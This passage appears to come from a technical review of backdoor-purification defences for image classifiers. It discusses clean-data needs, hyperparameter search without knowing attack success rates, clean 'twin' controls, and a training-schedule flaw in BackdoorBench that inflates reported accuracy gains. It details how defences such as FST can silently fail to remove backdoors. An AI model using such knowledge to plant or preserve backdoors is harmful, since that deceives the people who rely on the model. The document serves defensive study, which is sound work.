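The number of clean examples needed depends on the task as well as the method. Min and colleagues used a tuning set of 2% of the training data for CIFAR-10, or 100 images per class. They used 5% for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet because a smaller set would have hurt accuracy. This was still only 25 images per class, or 2,500 images in total for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

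Removing a backdoor seems to take less data than preserving accuracy. With 50 CIFAR-10 images in total, FST still had an overall ASR below 2%. Wei and colleagues varied D3's tuning set from 500 to 5,000 images. D3 removed the backdoors at every size, but accuracy fell as the set shrank.

Some methods use less data, such as ANP, which uses 500 images, and OrthoPurify, which uses 64 examples. Lethe's default of 10% clean data was about 1,600 messages for an emotion-classification task and 1,000 conversations for the chat task. Chen and colleagues varied this share from 5% to 80% against two attacks and found that more clean data lowered the ASR but made training take longer.

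These figures leave out the examples a defender needs for choosing settings. Accuracy on the tuning images themselves is a poor guide, because the model has just trained on them, so the defender has to hold some back. Suppose the defender sets aside 200 of the 1,000 images. For a model with 93% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. A rule such as "keep accuracy above 92%" is then hard to apply to a model whose true accuracy is 93%. The 0.37-point gain in accuracy that made λ = 40 look best for D3 is less than one image in 200.

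### The search for settings

For FST, Min and colleagues set α to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on GTSRB, and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-fold range. They also cut the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 on the last two datasets to avoid a large loss of accuracy.

Part of the variation in α may come from the length of the head. The inner product of two heads of length C lies between −C² and C², so the penalty can change by at most 2αC². If one model's head is twice as long as another's, the same α gives a penalty with four times the range. Dividing the penalty by C² would remove this difference and might make α easier to reuse on a new model.

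Results are less sensitive to α within one dataset. On CIFAR-10, every value tested from 0.1 upwards kept the ASR below 5%. It is harder to find the right range for a new dataset or network.

The search takes little computation with FST because each run is short. Trying six values of α with three learning rates takes 18 runs, or 180,000 gradient evaluations on CIFAR-10, slightly fewer than one run of the simplified FT-SAM. Doing the same search with FT-SAM would take 3.6 million, nearly three quarters of the number needed to train the model. Some settings take less computation to vary. ANP, for example, can reuse one set of trained masks for every cut-off and only has to measure accuracy again.

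But a fast search is of limited use if the defender can measure only clean accuracy, which can be nearly the same whether or not the backdoor has been removed. Iwahana and colleagues ran FST with the published values of α on their own backdoored models. On GTSRB, the six purified models had accuracies between 88.84% and 90.47%, while their attack success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. On CIFAR-10, accuracies were between 93.11% and 93.88%, and attack success rates ranged from 0.98% to 100%.

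Choosing the largest α that keeps accuracy above 92% would have helped on CIFAR-10, where accuracy had fallen by only 0.29 points on average, leaving room for a larger α. On GTSRB, the same rule would probably have made things worse. FST had reduced the BadNets model's accuracy from 95.08% to 89.49% without weakening the backdoor, and a defender who saw that loss would have lowered α.

Other methods need a similar search. For the same three datasets, Iwahana and colleagues set ANP's mask cut-off to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.001, and the weight β in their own method to 0.5, 2.0 and 0.1. Their method also needs clean models to set its threshold for flagging the target class. Training even one clean model from scratch would take far more computing time than the purification and would require clean training data that the defender lacks.

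Some bad settings are easy to spot. When Iwahana and colleagues applied TSBD with its published pruning settings to their BadNets model, accuracy dropped to 29.22%. They had already replaced its second stage with ordinary fine-tuning because the original version reduced accuracy too much. A defender would notice this drop and try again. FST's failure against BadNets on CIFAR-10 would be harder to notice because it looked like a success.

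Researchers can use the attack success rate to tune the methods they compare, as Min and colleagues did with ANP's cut-off and FT-SAM's ρ. The published computing time and data for a defence therefore usually cover one run with good settings, which a defender has to find without knowing the attack success rate.

To get around this, the defender could plant a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a copy of the suspect model and choose settings that remove it. This would take some extra training, and the settings might still be too weak to remove the attacker's backdoor, which the model learned over a much longer training run.

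## The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on purification report how far clean accuracy fell and usually attribute the drop to removing the backdoor. They measure it by comparing the backdoored model's accuracy before and after the defence. The drop therefore includes any damage the defence would do to a model without a backdoor, and it depends on the backdoored model's initial accuracy.

### Running the defence on a never-poisoned twin

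In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) separated these effects with a control model. For each backdoored model, they trained a twin with the same recipe and seed but without effective poison, then ran the same defence on both. They acknowledge that Abad and colleagues had already recommended this kind of control, and that Peng and colleagues had reported how much accuracy a clean model lost after their own defence was applied.

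BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins had ten poisoned images among 50,000. Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its ASR before any defence was below 5%. With Blended, ten images raised the ASR to between 11% and 16%, so they used only one for that attack. They also bypassed the restriction and trained some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the measured losses by at most 0.35 points.

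The control splits the reported loss into two parts:

reported loss = twin's loss + remainder.

Plain fine-tuning against BadNets lowered the backdoored models' clean accuracy from about 91.65% to 90.64%, a reported loss of 1.01 points. The twins' accuracy fell from 93.71% to 93.58%, a loss of 0.13 points. The difference between the two losses is 0.88 points.

The next table gives the same split for seven defences, in percentage points. The models are PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The averages cover up to eleven seeds and include only runs in which the defence removed the backdoor.

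| Defence | Reported loss | Twin's loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

All seven defences cost the twin some accuracy, from 0.13 points for fine-tuning to 5.70 for I-BAU. SAU and I-BAU cost the twin more than they cost the backdoored model, and fine-pruning, which seemed to be free, cost the twin about a point. (ABL is missing because it cost the twins 33 points. It unlearns the examples that the network fits fastest, and in a twin those are nearly all clean.)

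The twin's loss matters to anyone who purifies a model as a precaution. If the model has a backdoor with probability p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × reported loss.

At p = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 0.92 for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning has the lower expected loss only when p is above about 0.43. Published tables give the loss at p = 1, so a cautious defender who relies on them can choose the wrong method. Xu and colleagues found four reversals of this kind with BadNets, but no statistically significant ones with WaNet or Blended.

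Even the twin's loss can be an underestimate if the defense's settings come from an unrealistic search. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's mask cut-off using the ASR on test images. A twin has no backdoor, so its ASR is only noise, and the search often selects a cut-off that prunes very little. When Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off by accuracy alone, ANP's accuracy loss on the BadNets twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

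### Why the remainder is not the price of removal

The remainder isn't necessarily accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The backdoored models in the table started 2.06 points below their twins, and a difference in starting accuracy can create a remainder by itself.

Suppose a defence brings every model to 93% accuracy, whatever its accuracy before. A twin that starts at 94% loses one point. A backdoored model that starts at 92% gains one, so its reported loss is −1, and subtracting the twin's loss leaves a remainder of −2. Yet both models end at 93%, and removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy.

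An alternative is to compare only the final accuracies. After fine-tuning, the backdoored BadNets models were 2.94 points less accurate than the twins, which is the sum of the 0.88-point remainder and the initial 2.06-point gap. This comparison has the opposite problem: it attributes to the defence damage that the poisoning had already done.

Correcting for the gap requires knowing how much accuracy a defence recovers when a model starts lower for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tried to measure this with clean models they had deliberately weakened in two ways. One group was trained on data with 3% of the labels wrong and started 1.21 points below the twins. The other was trained on three quarters of the data and started 1.12 points below. Neither group had a backdoor, so no accuracy was lost to removing one. The remainder was −0.65 for the first group and +0.25 for the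 second, though the second figure could be due to chance.

The two groups differed because the defences largely repaired the damage from wrong labels but not the damage from missing data. Extrapolating the two groups' results to a gap of 2.06 points therefore gives very different corrections. The reported loss averages 2.34 points over the seven defences in the table, of which the remainder is 15%. Removal would account for 64% of the loss under the first correction and −3% under the second. Xu and colleagues therefore publish the remainder uncorrected, which seems right to me only because neither correction has better support than the other.

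Subtraction also assumes that the defence does the same thing to both models. This assumption can fail with Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it detects a trigger. In a second set of tests, its repairs lowered the clean accuracy of backdoored models by 0.78 points. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair clean twins as well, the twins lost 3.40 points. In a backdoored model, the search finds a small, real trigger that the network can unlearn with little loss of accuracy. A clean model has no such trigger, so the search produces a large, diffuse pattern, and unlearning it reduces accuracy more.

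### A learning rate that never falls

Some defences appear to raise clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a BackdoorBench setting unrelated to the defences.

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and most recipes reduce it as training goes on. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks (WaNet, Input-aware and Bpp), the first reduction is due at epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never takes effect. The attacks' original code trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the run without changing the schedule. The resulting models are undertrained, and further training on clean images improves them whether or not they have a backdoor.

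To test this, Xu and colleagues swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table gives the twins' accuracy before any defence, in percent, and their loss from three defences, in percentage points, with negative values for gains.

| Attack | Learning rate | Accuracy before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never falls (original setting) | 91.50 | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
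| WaNet | falls | 94.18 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets | falls (original setting) | 93.71 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets | never falls | 91.09 | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The sign reversed in both directions and followed the schedule in 131 of the 132 combinations of seed and defence. Xu and colleagues had predicted this in writing before they ran the swapped versions. On the backdoored WaNet models, the average gain from the three defences shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

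Fine-tuning brought all four groups of twins to a clean accuracy of 93.4% to 93.7%, although they had started up to 3.1 points apart. The final accuracy therefore depended mainly on the defence, so the reported loss depended mainly on the starting accuracy. I-BAU, by contrast, barely changed the accuracy of the undertrained twins but lowered that of the others by about five points, so the others finished below the undertrained twins despite starting higher.

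The sign also reversed with Bpp, on CIFAR-100, and for fine-tuning on VGG19-BN. The evidence for Input-aware is less direct because none of its twins had a low enough ASR to serve as a control. But reducing the learning rate during training raised the backdoored model's accuracy from 91.21% to 93.09%, as the explanation predicts.

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that a defence has removed the backdoor. Xu and colleagues reproduced the problem in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, by shortening its WaNet training so that the learning rate never fell. Fine-tuning then raised the backdoored models' accuracy by 8.24 points but did not remove the backdoor from any of them.

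The learning-rate schedule can also affect whether the backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed BadNets in all 33 runs with the normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell.

### The size of the clean tuning set

A defender with more clean data can recover more of the clean accuracy lost to the defence. Xu and colleagues measured this on ten ResNet-18 models with no backdoor, using fine-pruning to remove 30% of the channels. Clean accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the tuning set was 1% of the training data, 2.17 points at 5% and 0.28 points at 100%.

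With plain fine-tuning, by contrast, the loss of clean accuracy rose from 0.28 points with 1% of the data to 1.06 with 10%, then disappeared with 100%. When the number of epochs is fixed, a larger set means more training steps, which at first move the model further from its original weights. Although the loss was small with 1% of the data, fine-tuning with so little data did not remove the backdoor from any of the ten corresponding poisoned models.

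On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by about one point less with a 5% tuning set, the usual size for D3, than with a 2% set, the usual size for FST. The published accuracy losses of FST and D3 are also about one point, so they do not show which method lowers accuracy less.

### How the defence effectiveness rating hides gains

The DER counts any gain in accuracy as zero. For D3 on WaNet, the ASR fell by 89.69 points while accuracy rose by 2.06. The score is

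(0.8969 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.948,

exactly what it would be if accuracy had not changed. Without this clipping it would be 0.959.

Clipping keeps the DER within its intended maximum of 100. Without it, D3's result on Input-aware would score 100.2. But a reader who sees only the DER cannot tell that accuracy rose, which is a sign that the model may have been undertrained. In BackdoorBench's public results for CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that clipping hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 results for the three attacks with undertrained models, and in none of the 25 results for five attacks with normally trained models.

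Averages over several attacks can mislead in the same way. Lin and colleagues reported that their pruning method, TSBD, raised average accuracy slightly, from 91.34% to 91.70%. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on WaNet's twins, it raised accuracy by 1.11 points with the original schedule but lowered it by 2.59 points when the learning rate fell normally. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found two that relied on such results to claim that the defence does not reduce accuracy.

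Comparisons between defences on the same backdoored model are much more reliable, because every defence starts from the same accuracy. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the DER with the BadNets twin's accuracy as the starting point, the ranking of the eight main defences stayed the same within every attack.

### What this implies for D3 and FST

Wei and colleagues tested D3 on models downloaded from BackdoorBench or trained with its default settings, so the schedule problem very probably affects their results. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

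| Attack | Before | After plain fine-tuning | After D3 | Change with D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 | 89.96 | 90.77 | −0.55 |
| Blended | 93.47 | 92.78 | 92.29 | −1.18 |
| Low-frequency | 93.19 | 92.37 | 92.37 | −0.82 |
| WaNet | 91.25 | 93.48 | 93.31 | +2.06 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 | 93.12 | 92.96 | +2.29 |

D3 raised accuracy only on WaNet and Input-aware, the two attacks in the table whose learning rate never falls. Plain fine-tuning raised it slightly more on both, so the gains probably come from the extra training rather than D3's distance term. D3 appears to raise accuracy by an average of 0.36 points over all five attacks. On the other three, it lowers accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, which is probably closer to its effect on a fully trained model.

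A model that starts with low accuracy does not always gain accuracy when its backdoor is removed. The BadNets model started about as low as the WaNet model, but fine-tuning and D3 both lowered its accuracy further. Its learning rate had fallen normally during training, so the poisoned data probably caused its low accuracy. A small clean set may not repair that kind of damage.

D3 also raised clean accuracy on one Blended model and lowered it on another that was trained differently. In the test of an attacker who plants the backdoor in a flat minimum, D3 raised a Blended model's accuracy from 89.77% to 91.13%. In the main test, it lowered the accuracy of a Blended model that started at 93.47%. The attack and the defence were the same in both tests, so the difference probably comes from how the backdoored models were trained.

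The evidence for FST is weaker. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Min and colleagues, WaNet is the only attack on which FST raised accuracy, and it did so at all three poisoning rates:

- from 91.14% to 91.56% at a rate of 5%;
- from 90.71% to 91.83% at 1%;
- from 90.75% to 91.70% at 0.5%.

The other models all started above 94% accuracy, and FST lowered the accuracy of every one. The average drop is 0.99 points over all 19 settings and 1.33 points without WaNet.

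Min and colleagues also used BackdoorBench to plant their backdoors, so the schedule is a plausible cause. But they may have changed the training settings, and WaNet can lower accuracy by itself. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the backdoored WaNet model was still about 1.5 points less accurate than its twin when the learning rate fell normally. The pattern does not hold on GTSRB, where FST lowered accuracy on WaNet at every poisoning rate and raised it on Blended at 1%.

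Testing FST and D3 on a clean twin would settle much of this. The audit by Xu and colleagues covered 16 defences but did not include either method, and the main comparisons by Wei and colleagues and Min and colleagues use only backdoored models. Both methods would probably reduce a clean twin's accuracy somewhat, because they would move its head away from weights that serve only the ordinary task.

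The test would not need a separate twin for every attack. Xu and colleagues found that another clean model trained with the same recipe could replace the twin, with an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. If FST and D3 are as consistent across seeds, a few clean models would be enough to detect a loss of one or two points.

Such a test would be most informative on larger networks. The audit's image experiments cover only small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with a poisoning rate of 10%. FST's largest losses were on pre-trained Swin Transformers. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered average accuracy from 85.22% to 79.67%, while FT-init, which lacks the penalty, lowered it to 80.38%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from replacing the head and retraining on a small dataset, which would probably also make a clean model less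 accurate.
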